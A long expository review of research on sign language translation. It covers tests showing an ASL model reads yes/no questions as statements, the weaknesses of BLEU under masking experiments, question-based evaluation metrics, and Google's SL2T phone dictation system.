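In *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit*, Brown, Ranum and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field neglects these signs. Most datasets offer only subtitles or glosses, and both record depicting signs and enactment poorly, if at all. In their view, models that translate without glosses often have the same problem, because they still tend to match coarse features of the hands to text. Researchers who work on generating signing seldom check whether the output includes depicting signs or enactment. This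 argument is based on a review of the literature rather than a new experiment. Several of the researchers also worked on the pointing study or the Surrey review, so the three papers are not independent evidence.

Interpreted television may make the shortage worse. Besides omissions like those in the weather forecasts, Brown and colleagues cite studies of interpreters in general, which suggest that people working live simplify the structure of what they hear and rely on stock phrases. A model trained on interpreters' signing may have fewer chances to learn how a deaf storyteller sets up a scene and acts it out. This is uncertain, because the benchmark's high share of depicting signs suggests that interpreters on recorded programmes use plenty of them.

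Some researchers are working on ways to write down what glosses omit. Three papers in ELRA's *Proceedings of the LREC2026 12th Workshop* (2026), from a meeting on the computer processing of signed languages, address this in work on generation and training data. Filhol and Martinod use a formal notation called AZee, which applies the same rules to depicting and lexical signs, to describe part of a French Sign Language collection that is rich in depicting signs. They present it as a step towards animating depiction automatically. Gibet and colleagues add details of space and shape to glosses so that an avatar can reproduce them. Barberà and colleagues record movements in Catalan Sign Language and use them to generate thousands of directional forms of verbs such as "give".

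Recognition still needs far more annotated video. According to Brown and colleagues, linguists have annotated only about 15% of the video in the BSL Corpus, the best source of natural BSL conversation. The SignGPT project, a five-year collaboration between Surrey, Oxford and University College London, aims to increase the amount of annotated BSL tenfold with semi-automatic tools. As of May 2026, its most developed tools found the boundaries between signs and matched signs to dictionary entries, which mainly helps with lexical signs. Its tools for tracking pointing signs were still in development.

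## Yes/no questions in ASL that a translation model reads as statements

Researchers can test whether a translation model uses a signer's face by hiding the face and seeing whether the results change. Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this with an ASL-to-English model in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, also hiding the hands, mouth, brows and body in various combinations. The model almost always treated yes/no questions as statements, and hiding the brows made no difference. Their other results suggest that a bias towards statements contributes to these errors at least as much as a failure to use the face.

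### Two English sentences for each video

The test set, ASL Minimal Translation Pairs, has 1,275 items. Each has an ASL video, a correct English translation and a second English sentence that differs from the translation in one respect. Both sentences are good English, so a model needs the video to tell which one is right.

The videos come from a collection of 2,048 ASL utterances by four signers. Linguists had already annotated the signs, the movements of the head and mouth, the gaze and the grammatical function of these signals, so the researchers could search for every sentence with, say, a depicting sign. They then altered the English translations to test nine things:

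| Tested | Items | Matches the video | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | The movie starts at 7. | The movie starts at 8. |
| Fingerspelling | 170 | Ann hates fish but likes chicken. | Beth hates fish but likes chicken. |
| Depicting signs | 150 | Are the friends going out? | Is the friend going out? |
| Conditionals | 205 | If I see my friend, I will be thrilled. | When I see my friend, I will be thrilled. |
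| Negative sentences | 104 | Bob hasn't sent the letter. | Bob has sent the letter. |
| Positive sentences | 104 | Bob read a book. | Bob didn't read a book. |
| Wh-questions (who, when, how) | 123 | When did father arrive home? | How did father arrive home? |
| Yes/no questions | 150 | Are Jen and Joe married? | Jen and Joe are married. |
| Statements | 150 | All the men left together. | Did all the men leave together? |

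The test doesn't ask the model to write a translation. It measures how probable the model finds each of the two sentences, given the video. A translation model builds a sentence piece by piece, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. The surprisal of a piece is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely pieces have high surprisal. For a sentence of *n* pieces, the score is the average:

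S = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The researchers subtract the score of the matching sentence from the score of the other one. If the result is above zero, the model favours the matching sentence and the item counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of correct items, and random guessing would give 50%.

As an invented example, suppose the pieces are whole words and punctuation marks and the logarithms are base 2, so a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, 1/4 has 2, and 1/16 has 4.

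| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are | Jen | and | Joe | married | ? | |
| Surprisal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Statement | Jen | and | Joe | are | married | . | |
| Surprisal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the signer asked the question, the difference is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and the model gets the item wrong. The high surprisal of "Are" as a first word accounts for most of the difference. Suppose the signer's raised brows double the probability of "Are", from 1/16 to 1/8. The question's average falls to about 1.83 and the difference shrinks to −0.33, so the model still gets the item wrong. A model can therefore respond to the brows without any improvement in its measured accuracy.

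### The model and what reaches it

The tested model combines SHuBERT and ByT5. Gueuwou, Du and colleagues built it in *SHuBERT* (2024), and three of them also worked on the new test, so the team was partly examining its own system. Karabüklü and colleagues chose it because no other available model offered all of what they needed: public weights and training data, access to the probabilities, and separate inputs for separate parts of the body.

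SHuBERT splits the video into four streams, one for each hand, one for the face and one for the upper body. The body stream tracks only seven points: the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists. SHuBERT was trained on about 984 hours of ASL video without translations. The training program hid short stretches of the streams, and SHuBERT had to predict which of 256 typical hand, face or body configurations belonged there. ByT5, a language model already trained on text in many languages, then turns SHuBERT's output into English one byte, or roughly one letter, at a time.

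The face stream lacks detail even when it isn't hidden. Partly for privacy, Gueuwou and colleagues grey out everything except the areas around the eyes and mouth, then blur the whole face. They also drop every second frame of the video. Some information about the brows seems to remain. When they displayed five randomly chosen groups of similar faces from the training data, one group consisted mainly of faces with open mouths and raised eyebrows.

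The model was among the best trained on public data by standard metrics. It scored 16.2 BLEU on How2Sign, a dataset of ASL instructional videos, but Gueuwou and colleagues call its absolute performance "still quite poor".

### Hiding the hands, the brows and the face

Karabüklü and colleagues repeated the test eight times, greying out a different combination of parts of the input each time. The table shows the percentage accuracy for four of these combinations and for the full input. It separates the conditionals and yes/no questions marked partly with the hands (155 and 57 videos) from those marked only with the face, head and body (50 and 93).

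| Tested | All visible | No eyes or brows | No face | No hands | No hands or face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 55 |
| Fingerspelling | 78 | 75 | 72 | 49 | 43 |
| Depicting signs | 63 | 62 | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| Wh-questions | 75 | 74 | 76 | 66 | 67 |
| Negative sentences | 80 | 77 | 77 | 69 | 68 |
| Positive sentences | 65 | 68 | 66 | 34 | 28 |
| Conditionals, with hands | 70 | 72 | 70 | 56 | 54 |
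| Conditionals, without hands | 68 | 68 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Statements | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Yes/no questions, with hands | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes/no questions, without hands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |

The model clearly depends on the hands. Without them, its accuracy on fingerspelling and depicting signs is no better than chance. Even with everything visible, it scores only 63% on depicting signs, though the items are fairly easy. In the example about the friends, the model only has to tell a group from a single person.

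The face also has some influence. Accuracy on numbers falls from 87% to 77% without the face, and to 78% when only the mouth is hidden. Mouthing is probably the reason, since a signer who mouths "seven" gives the model a second cue to the number. The researchers couldn't check this because the annotations don't record mouthing.

By contrast, the model got 4% of one set of yes/no questions right and 9% of the other, and neither figure changed when the signers' eyes and brows were hidden.

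### A bias towards statements

A model with no information about the brows and no bias towards either reading would get about half of the yes/no questions right. A score of 4% means the model favours the statement nearly every time. The video has little effect on this bias. When the hands and face are both hidden, leaving only seven points on the upper body as input, the model still favours the statement at least nine times out of ten, whether the signer made a statement or asked a question.

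This preference probably comes from the part of the system that produces English. Statements far outnumber questions in most writing, and very likely in the captions that the model learned from, so the model is less likely to produce a sentence that begins with "Are". Karabüklü and colleagues call the pattern a declarative bias but don't trace its source.

The 57 questions that the hands also helped to mark are good evidence for this explanation. The model uses information from the hands well elsewhere, so if its only problem were the face, these questions should have been much easier than the other 93. It got two of the 57 right. Better eyebrow tracking alone would be unlikely to fix these errors.

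None of this proves that the model can detect the brows. It favoured the question for about 10 of the 150 videos in which the signer asked one, and for four or five of the 150 in which the signer didn't. The difference is tiny, but a bias this strong towards statements could hide a weak response to the brows, as in the invented example. A better test would use two videos with the same signs, one with raised brows and one without, and check whether the gap between the two English sentences changes. The existing items pair two English sentences with one video, so they can't isolate the effect of the brows.

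The conditionals are a better test of whether the model uses the face, because its accuracy on them isn't near zero. In 50 videos, only non-manual features such as raised brows show that the sentence means "if". The model scored 68% on these with everything visible, 68% with the eyes and brows hidden, and 70% with the face hidden. If it were using the brows, hiding them should have lowered its score. But each video in this set is worth two percentage points, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Much of the 68% may also reflect a preference for natural English, since "If I see my friend, I will be thrilled" is arguably more natural than the version with "when". The model scored 60% even with both the hands and face hidden.

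This problem applies to the 50% baseline in general, because a model that knows English but can't see the signer may score above or below 50%, depending on the sentences. On wh-questions, the model scored 67% with the hands and face hidden, only 8 points below its score with everything visible. With only the hands hidden, it scored 69% on negative sentences and 34% on positive ones, so it chose the negative version about two thirds of the time whatever the signer had said. This is possibly because the score is averaged per letter, and a word like "didn't" adds several letters that are easy to predict. Only negation and yes/no questions were tested in both directions, so they are the only topics where this kind of bias can be separated from real understanding.

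Two of the other tests are also weaker evidence about the face than they appear. The wh-question items swap one question word for another, but lowered brows can accompany any wh-question, so reading them doesn't help a model tell "when" from "how". In negative sentences, hiding the face doesn't fully hide a headshake, because the body stream still includes the position of the nose. When the researchers removed both face and body, accuracy on negative sentences fell from 80% to 71%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

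### Training without the face

If the face is greyed out only after training, a model may do badly because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks information from the face. Karabüklü and colleagues therefore trained two new versions from scratch, one without the face and one with only the hands.

| Tested | Original | Trained without face | Trained on hands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 76 | 73 |
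| Wh-questions | 75 | 54 | 63 |
| Conditionals, with hands | 70 | 89 | 61 |
| Conditionals, without hands | 68 | 72 | 46 |
| Statements | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Yes/no questions, with hands | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Yes/no questions, without hands | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Both versions were still biased towards statements. Unexpectedly, accuracy on wh-questions fell from 75% to 54%. Hiding the face from the original model had left this figure at 76%, so seeing the face apparently helped during training, even though the finished model could choose the right question word just as well without it. This is possible because SHuBERT learns partly by predicting hidden stretches of the face from the hands, and the reverse, which could teach it more about the hands.

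Much of this may also be chance. Removing the face raised accuracy on one set of conditionals from 70% to 89%, and it is hard to see why a model would understand "if" so much better with less information. The hands-only version also did better on wh-questions than the version with hands and body. Training the same model twice can give noticeably different results, but the researchers report only one result for each version and don't explain the differences. Training each version several times would show whether the fall in accuracy on wh-questions is real. For now, that fall is a reason to doubt that the model didn't use the face.

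These results come from one model and four signers. Another model might receive a sharper image of the face, or its language model might favor statements less. For this model, the very low scores on yes/no questions are not in doubt, because sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 10 out of 150 and half. The difference between 4% and 9% is not meaningful with sets this small.

### Why the usual score missed it

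Karabüklü and colleagues also had the model write its own translations of the same videos and scored them with BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close a translation is in meaning to a reference. The average score was 0.51 for statements and 0.52 for yes/no questions marked only by the face, head and body. But on the paired sentences, the model's accuracy was 97% for the statements and 9% for those questions.

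BLEURT compares whole sentences, and this model's translations usually contain several errors. When a signer asked "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?", the model produced "Why do you think this is ASL?" This translation scored only about 0.24, although the model had correctly recognized a question beginning with "why". As with BLEU, a translation that loses only the question can still score well. Across the different masks, BLEURT and accuracy on yes/no questions were slightly negatively correlated (−0.17).

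A score for the whole sentence is still useful for judging a translation's overall quality. The paired test can't judge this, because a model could choose the right sentence in every pair and still write bad translations.

### Adding the face to other models

Other researchers have instead given a model more information about the face and measured the improvement. *FEA-SLT* (Tu and Weng, 2026) adds a separate face stream to a gloss-free translation model. Tu and Weng had too few sign language videos with labelled expressions to train the face stream, so they used a network already trained to recognise emotions such as anger and surprise in photographs.

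The face stream raised BLEU-4 from 24.76 to 26.38 on the German weather forecasts and from 21.48 to 22.94 on CSL-Daily, a collection of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language. Both gains are statistically significant for the trained models, but Tu and Weng trained each version only once. With a face stream from a general image network, the model scored 25.58 on the forecasts, so about half of the gain there came from adding a separate view of the face and the rest from training on emotions.

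The signs for "snow" and "hotter" look almost alike on the hands, but the face can help distinguish them. An earlier model without the face stream translated one of the forecasts as saying that Saturday could be hotter again. The new model, which has the face stream, correctly translated the sign as "snow."

To test questions, Tu and Weng took 116 Chinese test sentences that contain a question mark, removed all the words and compared only the punctuation. The score rose from the baseline's 64.94 to 68.63 out of 100. The baseline was thus already placing many of the question marks, which the ASL model did not do for yes/no questions. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because the Chinese set includes open questions, which are easier to identify from the hands. The baseline also turned "Who sent the WeChat message?" into a statement and "This month, I swim every day" into a question about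 why.

The improvement was larger on 84 sentences, 65 of them questions, that the researchers had picked for their visible facial expressions, with BLEU-4 rising from 24.57 to 30.22. This is encouraging, but they found the sentences by searching for question words and words like "afraid", so the hand signs conveyed much of the meaning here too. Tu and Weng acknowledge a further risk in borrowing from emotion recognition. Signers may raise their brows in surprise or to ask a yes/no question, and the model has no explicit way to distinguish a surprised statement from a calm question.

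The evidence that seeing the mouth helps is stronger for recognition than for translation. In *The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition*, Pham and Avramidis (2025) trained two models to recognise 12 common German Sign Language signs, chosen at random from a large corpus. With the upper body alone, one model identified 80.5% of the clips. Adding a close-up of the mouth raised this to 88.2%, while adding the eyes gave 82.8%, which was not a significant change. The other model identified 84.0% with the upper body alone, and its gain from the mouth was too small to be significant. Six of the 12 signs use an extended index finger, so mouthing may have been unusually helpful in telling them apart. The weak result for the eyes is little evidence about questions, because each clip showed a single sign rather than a sentence that the brows could mark as a question.

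Even the mouth alone was enough to identify about half of the clips, compared with about one in twelve by guessing. In *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a model that received only hand landmarks confused the Azerbaijani signs for "tourist" and "travel" in 37% of cases. Adding facial features cut this to 11%, though the result covers only those two signs.

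*SignMouth* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a network trained for lip-reading to a translation system. The system beat earlier ones by 0.39 BLEU-4 points on the German forecasts and 0.64 on How2Sign. These gains are small, and the system differs from earlier ones in other ways too, so the mouth information may not account for all of the improvement.

Until recently, few researchers looked at the face separately. Pham and Avramidis cite a survey in which only 6% of recognition results from 2015 to 2020 explicitly used the head, 5% the mouth and 3% the eyes. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues still describe non-manual grammar as "only partially modeled or evaluated".

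Eyebrow movement is also hard to measure. *Testing MediaPipe Holistic for Linguistic Analysis of Nonmanual Markers in Sign Languages* (2024) evaluated a popular landmark tracker on questions in Kazakh-Russian Sign Language. The tracker detected raised brows across whole yes/no questions, but it showed smaller differences between sentence types than an older tool whose output the researchers had corrected for head movement. Signers often tilt their heads when they ask a question, and in a flat image a tilt can look like a change in the brows.

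Some researchers blur signers' faces to protect their privacy. *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024) reports that this only slightly reduces a translation model's performance. But a small drop in an overall score is weak evidence that blurring doesn't harm the translation of yes/no questions, because a model that already translates nearly all of them as statements can't get many more wrong.

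## Translation scores that stay high when the hands are hidden

BLEU, the standard score for sign language translation, can miss a lost question, as BLEURT did in the ASL test. A more basic weakness is that a model can keep much of its score when the signer's hands are hidden. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum and colleagues hid parts of the signer from six translation models and measured how far the scores fell. They also built an alternative test of how much of the content a reader could recover from each translation. Two of the four researchers, Simon Hadfield and Richard Bowden, had helped create PHOENIX-2014T, one of the two datasets they criticise.

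### How BLEU works

For each length of run from one to four words, BLEU takes the share of the output's runs that also appear in the reference translation. If those shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the formula that Artiaga and colleagues give works out as:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well by outputting only a few high-confidence words. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference, so an output half as long as the reference keeps about 37% of its score.

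Suppose the reference is "Tomorrow it will rain in the north and stay dry in the south", and the model writes "Tomorrow it will rain in the south and stay dry in the north".

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| 3 words | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 4 words | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

The score is 78 out of 100, far above anything these systems achieve on a real test set, for a forecast that is wrong in both halves of the country. The correct translation "Rain will reach northern areas tomorrow but the south stays dry" scores zero, because it has no run of three words in common with the reference. (Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, so a single zero does less harm in practice.)

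BLEU also penalizes rewording heavily in real output. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase four systems' translations of the German forecasts. BLEU fell by more than half for every system, from 28.2 to 12.7 for the best one, while BLEURT rose slightly.

### Hiding the hands and face

Ranum and colleagues used the German forecasts and CSL-Daily, a collection of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language, because both come with glosses. CSL-Daily has 20,654 videos, about 23 hours, of ten signers in a controlled setting. It covers much more than the weather, but it is also repetitive, because several people sign the same sentences. Its 1,176 test videos contain only 798 different sentences.

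Five of the six models are gloss-free in the versions that Mercanoglu Sincan, Low and colleagues rebuilt in a single codebase. The sixth, SingleStream, learned from glosses as well as sentences. The researchers changed only the test videos and didn't retrain the models.

On the original forecast videos, all six models scored between 21.1 and 23.6 BLEU. With both hands hidden, three of the five gloss-free models kept 80%, 81% and 83% of their scores. Hiding the face lowered scores more, leaving each of the six models with between 53% and 68%. With hands and face both hidden, the gloss-free models still averaged about 7.3 points. Ranum and colleagues conclude that a small gain in BLEU is not, on its own, evidence that a model understands signing better.

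That warning is sound, but the researchers go too far in describing the 7.3 points as what a model scores "while reading none of the signing", because the signer's arms and shoulders were still visible. The masks also followed the outline of each hand as it moved, which may have revealed some handshapes. When the researchers covered the hands and face with rectangles instead, the share of their scores that the models kept fell by roughly ten percentage points, though the overall pattern was the same.

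A test with random noise comes closer to removing the signing entirely. The noise replaced the video itself for SingleStream, and the numbers that the visual part of the system passes on for the gloss-free models. No model scored more than 1.2 points, so knowledge of how German forecasts usually sound adds very little to the score by itself. The models need some information from the video, but a rough impression of the signing seems to be enough for much of their usual score.

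The reason the face mattered so much on the forecasts is less clear. The models may use mouthing, which the experiment didn't separate from the rest of the face. The unfamiliar look of a masked face may also have lowered the scores, as in the tests on the ASL model.

### What a model can guess

Function words in German and Chinese, such as prepositions, articles and particles, are part of the explanation. They account for 37% of the BLEU score, averaged over the six models, when the credit for each matching run of words is divided equally among its words. German prepositions appear 1,155 times in the test sentences but only 57 times in the glosses, and they contribute 3.65 BLEU points.

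Function words are easy to guess because there are few of them. Ten account for three quarters of all their uses in the forecast test set. When noise replaced the signing, the models still produced 69% of the function words they had previously matched on the forecasts, and 78% on CSL-Daily. For content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, the figure was between 7% and 16%.

However, models don't get the 37% automatically. If they did, they would have scored about eight points on pure noise instead of 1.2 at most. BLEU multiplies the four shares together, so matching "in the" adds little to the score unless the surrounding words are also right. Glosses are also an imperfect guide to what the interpreter signed, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, an interpreter can show rain moving from north to south with the path of the hands, but a plain gloss would contain neither "from" nor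 "to".

Whole sentences can be predictable too. *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation* (Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues, 2026) compared each test sentence with the most similar sentence in the training data. One test forecast says that the wind will be light to moderate and fresh "am meer" ("at the sea"), and a training sentence says the same with the synonym "an der see". GFSLT-VLP, one of the gloss-free models in *Beyond BLEU*, scored 4.6 on the quarter of forecasts least similar to the training data and 56.0 on the most similar quarter.

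Sentence length may explain some of that difference, since the most familiar quarter also has the shortest sentences. Repeating a stock phrase can also be correct, as when a forecaster says good evening. But 16% of this model's translations were exact copies of training sentences, compared with only 5% of the correct translations. On CSL-Daily, where exact copies were rare, the same model's score rose less steeply, from 4.0 to 22.2.

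Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, looked for guessing word by word. They compared the probability that a model gives to a word when it has the right video with the probability when it has the wrong video or none:

margin = log p(right video) − log p(wrong or no video, whichever is higher)

A margin near zero means the model would have given the word about the same probability without the signing. SpaMo, the gloss-free model in this study, had smaller margins than TwoStream-SLT, a gloss-based model, on both datasets. SpaMo also invented more content.

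The researchers then forced both models to begin a forecast with the words "ab den" ("from the"). SpaMo, the gloss-free model, continued fluently with "afternoon hours the rain or snow in the Alps eases", which had little to do with the signing. TwoStream-SLT broke off ungrammatically and described a strong low over the North Sea bringing snow, which was closer to the reference. SpaMo's output reads better, so someone who can't understand the signing would probably trust the less accurate translation.

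### A test based on questions

Ranum and colleagues propose scoring translations by the questions that a reader could answer from them, much as teachers test comprehension in a language class. An open language model, Qwen2.5-32B, does all the work:

1. It picks out pieces of content from the reference translation, such as people, actions, numbers, times, places and negation.
2. It writes multiple-choice questions about each piece. Each question has one right answer, four wrong ones and the option "not stated".
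3. It drops any question that it can't answer from the reference, that it can answer without reading anything, or that has more than one right answer.
4. It answers the remaining questions using only the system's translation. The score is the percentage it gets right.

For the sentence "Then a few cloud fields come", one question is how many cloud fields come, and the wrong answers include "many" and "one". About 5,900 of 10,000 candidate questions on the forecasts passed the checks, or roughly nine per sentence.

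The forecast that swaps north and south would fail on "Where will it stay dry?" but pass on "When will it rain?", so it would still get some credit. The researchers tested this kind of error on pairs of written English sentences with nearly the same words. True paraphrases scored 95.4% on average, and sentences with a different meaning scored 55.7%. This separates the two groups much better than BLEU does, but a sentence that gets the main point backwards can still pass half of its questions.

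The question test is also much less sensitive to wording than BLEU. In one collection of paraphrases, the score gap between a rewording and an unrelated sentence was about twice the typical variation among rewordings for BLEU, and 12.5 times that variation for the question test. These checks used written translations, so they show that the test compares texts well, but not that it measures how well a model understands signing.

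One person checked samples of the language model's work and judged 96% of 200 questions usable. The same person answered 50 questions using real system translations and agreed with the language model on 46. On the other four, the person chose "not stated" but the language model picked an answer. In one case, it marked a translation as giving the height of snowfall when the translation gave a different height. So the language model probably marks slightly too generously, though 50 questions and one judge aren't enough to establish by how much. Yazdani and colleagues found a related problem with language models that grade whole translations, which tended to give higher scores to text that another language model had reworded.

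The table gives BLEU scores and the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Forecasts, BLEU | Forecasts, questions | CSL-Daily, BLEU | CSL-Daily, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| SingleStream (with glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |

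On the forecasts, the five gloss-free models are too close to rank with confidence. SingleStream is 9.3 points ahead of the best of them, although its BLEU score is almost the same. On CSL-Daily, it leads by 20.4 points.

Ranum and colleagues call the lead invisible to BLEU, but this is true only of their own BLEU scores for the forecasts. SingleStream's published score was 27.6, the highest of the six, and it is unclear why it fell to 23.5 in their test. On CSL-Daily, the models rank in much the same order on BLEU and the question test. Some of the gloss-free models also scored far below their published results on CSL-Daily. C2RL, for example, scored 7.0 instead of 21.6, so its 11.6% on the questions may reflect a poor reproduction of the model.

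Other gloss-free systems do differ in how much content they preserve. *SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 2,350 questions on the same two datasets. Two gloss-free systems with BLEU scores of 25.7 and 24.3 on the forecasts answered 75.2% and 68.5% of the questions correctly. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table because the questions are different. On CSL-Daily, the better system got 56.7% of all questions right but only 25.3% of those about numbers.

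Ranum and colleagues also repeated the hiding experiment with their questions. The table shows how much of their original score on these questions the six models kept.

| Change to the video | Forecasts | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands hidden | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face hidden | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames in random order | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Random noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

On the forecasts, hiding the hands leaves most of the question score intact, so function words can't be the main reason BLEU stays high. The predictable test set seems to be a larger part of the problem, and a better metric can't make up for it. The masks followed the outline of the hands in both datasets, yet without the hands the same six designs lost nearly all of their score on CSL-Daily. A few visible cues may be enough to choose among familiar forecasts, but they help little when a sentence could be about somebody's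 knee operation.

### What this means for glosses

These results complicate the case against glosses. Plain glosses still omit much of the grammar, but models that learn from them seem to rely more on the signing and to translate more of the basic content correctly. Yazdani and colleagues used a language model to check 642 translated forecasts for invented content. It classed 24 of the gloss-based system's translations as complete inventions, compared with 59, 69 and 177 for three gloss-free systems.

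The evidence is narrow despite the number of papers. These comparisons all use TwoStream or its simpler variant SingleStream as the gloss-based model, so the advantage might come from some part of that design other than the glosses. The questions are also mostly about things that glosses record well, such as numbers, places and kinds of weather. A high score on them doesn't show that a model can follow a verb through signing space or recognise a yes/no question.

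Glosses can help train a model without being the translation stage's only input. Rejecting them entirely would rule out that use along with the old pipeline. The cost of glossing is a stronger objection, and it is why Alkain and colleagues still recommend gloss-free systems. They also cite recent work in which such systems sometimes outperform gloss-based ones. Researchers could also train on both a small glossed collection and a large unglossed one.

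### Scoring the signing itself

The question test and BLEU both rely on a written reference that isn't checked against the signing. In the German forecasts, a model that correctly omits a detail the interpreter left out will fail any question about that detail. If the interpreter conveyed something the announcer didn't say, no question will cover it. Deaf signers could write questions directly from the videos, though this would take far more time than generating them automatically.

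*SignBLEU* does compare signing with signing, but it scores systems that work in the opposite direction, turning text into labels for the hands, face and head. It divides the annotations into blocks, starting a new block whenever a signal begins or ends. It then counts matching sequences within one channel and matching combinations of signals that occur together. In the book question, an output with the correct hand signs but no raised brows would match the sequence BOOK POINT GIVE and miss the combination of GIVE with raised brows.

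Four native signers of Korean Sign Language ranked videos by their similarity to a reference video, to test whether the scores agree with human judgement. When the videos differed clearly in meaning, ordinary BLEU on the hand signs matched the signers' rankings best. The signers said they could ignore the face and still rank nearly all of these videos correctly. For 32 harder sets, in which the videos used almost the same hand signs, the versions of SignBLEU that included the face and head matched their rankings best.

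SignBLEU can only score what annotators have written down. It ignores how long a sign lasts, so it would miss the difference between the short and long versions of "cloud" in the German forecasts. It would also miss the direction of GIVE unless the labels included it. An ASL collection has the most layers of annotation of the three used to test SignBLEU, but it has only 1,874 examples.

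## Google's sign-to-text dictation on phones

In August 2026, Google released SL2T (sign-language-to-text), which translates ASL into written English on its Pixel 11 phones. It appears to lose much less in translation than earlier research models. Deaf users can sign to the front camera wherever they would otherwise type, for example to search the web, write a message or instruct Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They can also sign their side of a conversation in Live Transcribe, an app that shows speech as text. Google DeepMind reports in *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) that its testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English.

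Google had announced an earlier model, SignGemma, in 2025. Chawla (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind introduces SignGemma* that Google planned to release it later that year. SignGemma was trained on more than 10,000 hours of ASL video with English transcripts, according to MultiLingual's *Google Unveils On-Device Sign Language Model for Translators and LSPs*. SL2T was trained on more than 100,000 hours of video across more than 50 signed languages. About a quarter of that was ASL, roughly two and a half times as much as SignGemma had. By comparison, *YouTube-SL-25*, which Tanzer and Zhang (2025) introduced, has just over 3,000 hours.

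Google DeepMind reports that training on many signed languages together worked better than training on one, but gives no figures. It credits deaf partners with helping to collect data but doesn't otherwise say where the videos came from. The source matters because Brown and colleagues question how well interpreted television and videos scraped from social media represent ordinary signing.

### From camera to English

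The system works in three steps:

1. A tracker on the phone, MediaPipe Holistic, extracts pose landmarks from the camera picture.
2. The phone sends these coordinates to Google's server. The video never leaves the phone, which can discard it immediately.
3. SL2T translates the coordinates directly into English, and the text appears while the person is still signing.

SL2T translates the coordinates into English without using glosses, so it avoids the losses that glosses cause. It also has no fixed list of signs.

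Sending only coordinates protects the signer's privacy, but the server can't check them against the original image. If the tracker puts a finger in the wrong place, SL2T has to infer the right sign from the surrounding movement.

### A score of 70

Google's main evidence is a score on FLEURS-ASL, a public test that Tanzer (2024) created at Google. Five certified deaf interpreters translated 1,749 sentences from English Wikipedia into ASL, spending an estimated five to six hours preparing for each hour of recording. A model translates the signing back into English, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, compares the result with the original sentence.

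SL2T scored 70 without any training on the FLEURS-ASL videos. On this scale, the scores of about 0.5 in the ASL question test would be about 50. For comparison, the table includes earlier results from Tanzer and from Wizwand's *Sign Language Translation on FLEURS ASL (test)*, an online list of benchmark scores.

| Translator | BLEURT |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's 2024 model | 37.2 |
| SHuBERT | 41.2 |
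| Best earlier model in Wizwand's list | 45.4 |
| A deaf signer, on 40 sentences | 64.6 |
| SL2T | 70 |

Tanzer found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, understood virtually no ASL, so a model can score about 32 without really translating. SL2T scores nearly three times as far above that baseline as the best earlier model does. The scores may come from slightly different parts of the test, but that is very unlikely to explain SL2T's lead of almost 25 points. SL2T leads SHuBERT by even more, so it may not share SHuBERT's failures on yes/no questions.

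The scores don't show that SL2T translates better than a deaf signer, because the human score comes from one person translating 40 isolated sentences, some of which were hard to interpret without the rest of the article. In one case, the translator wrote that American troops would go to Syria, when in the original they were leaving, but got it right after watching the whole article. The interpreters had also followed an instruction to point for "he" instead of spelling it out, as if the viewer already knew who it was. The translator therefore wrote "they" for one television producer, then "he" once the article had made clear who he was.

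A model can also do better on text that was in its training data. Tanzer warns that the Wikipedia sentences may be in the data used to train language models, and that the interpreters may appear in other public videos. Google's published outputs are loose rewordings of the originals, which is some evidence against direct copying. Still, a model trained on text about the Cook Islands will more easily recognise a fingerspelled "Rarotonga".

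Google made both the test and the model, and Tanzer is on the core team that developed SL2T. This makes replication by outside researchers more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the result.

### Grey, claws and the past tense

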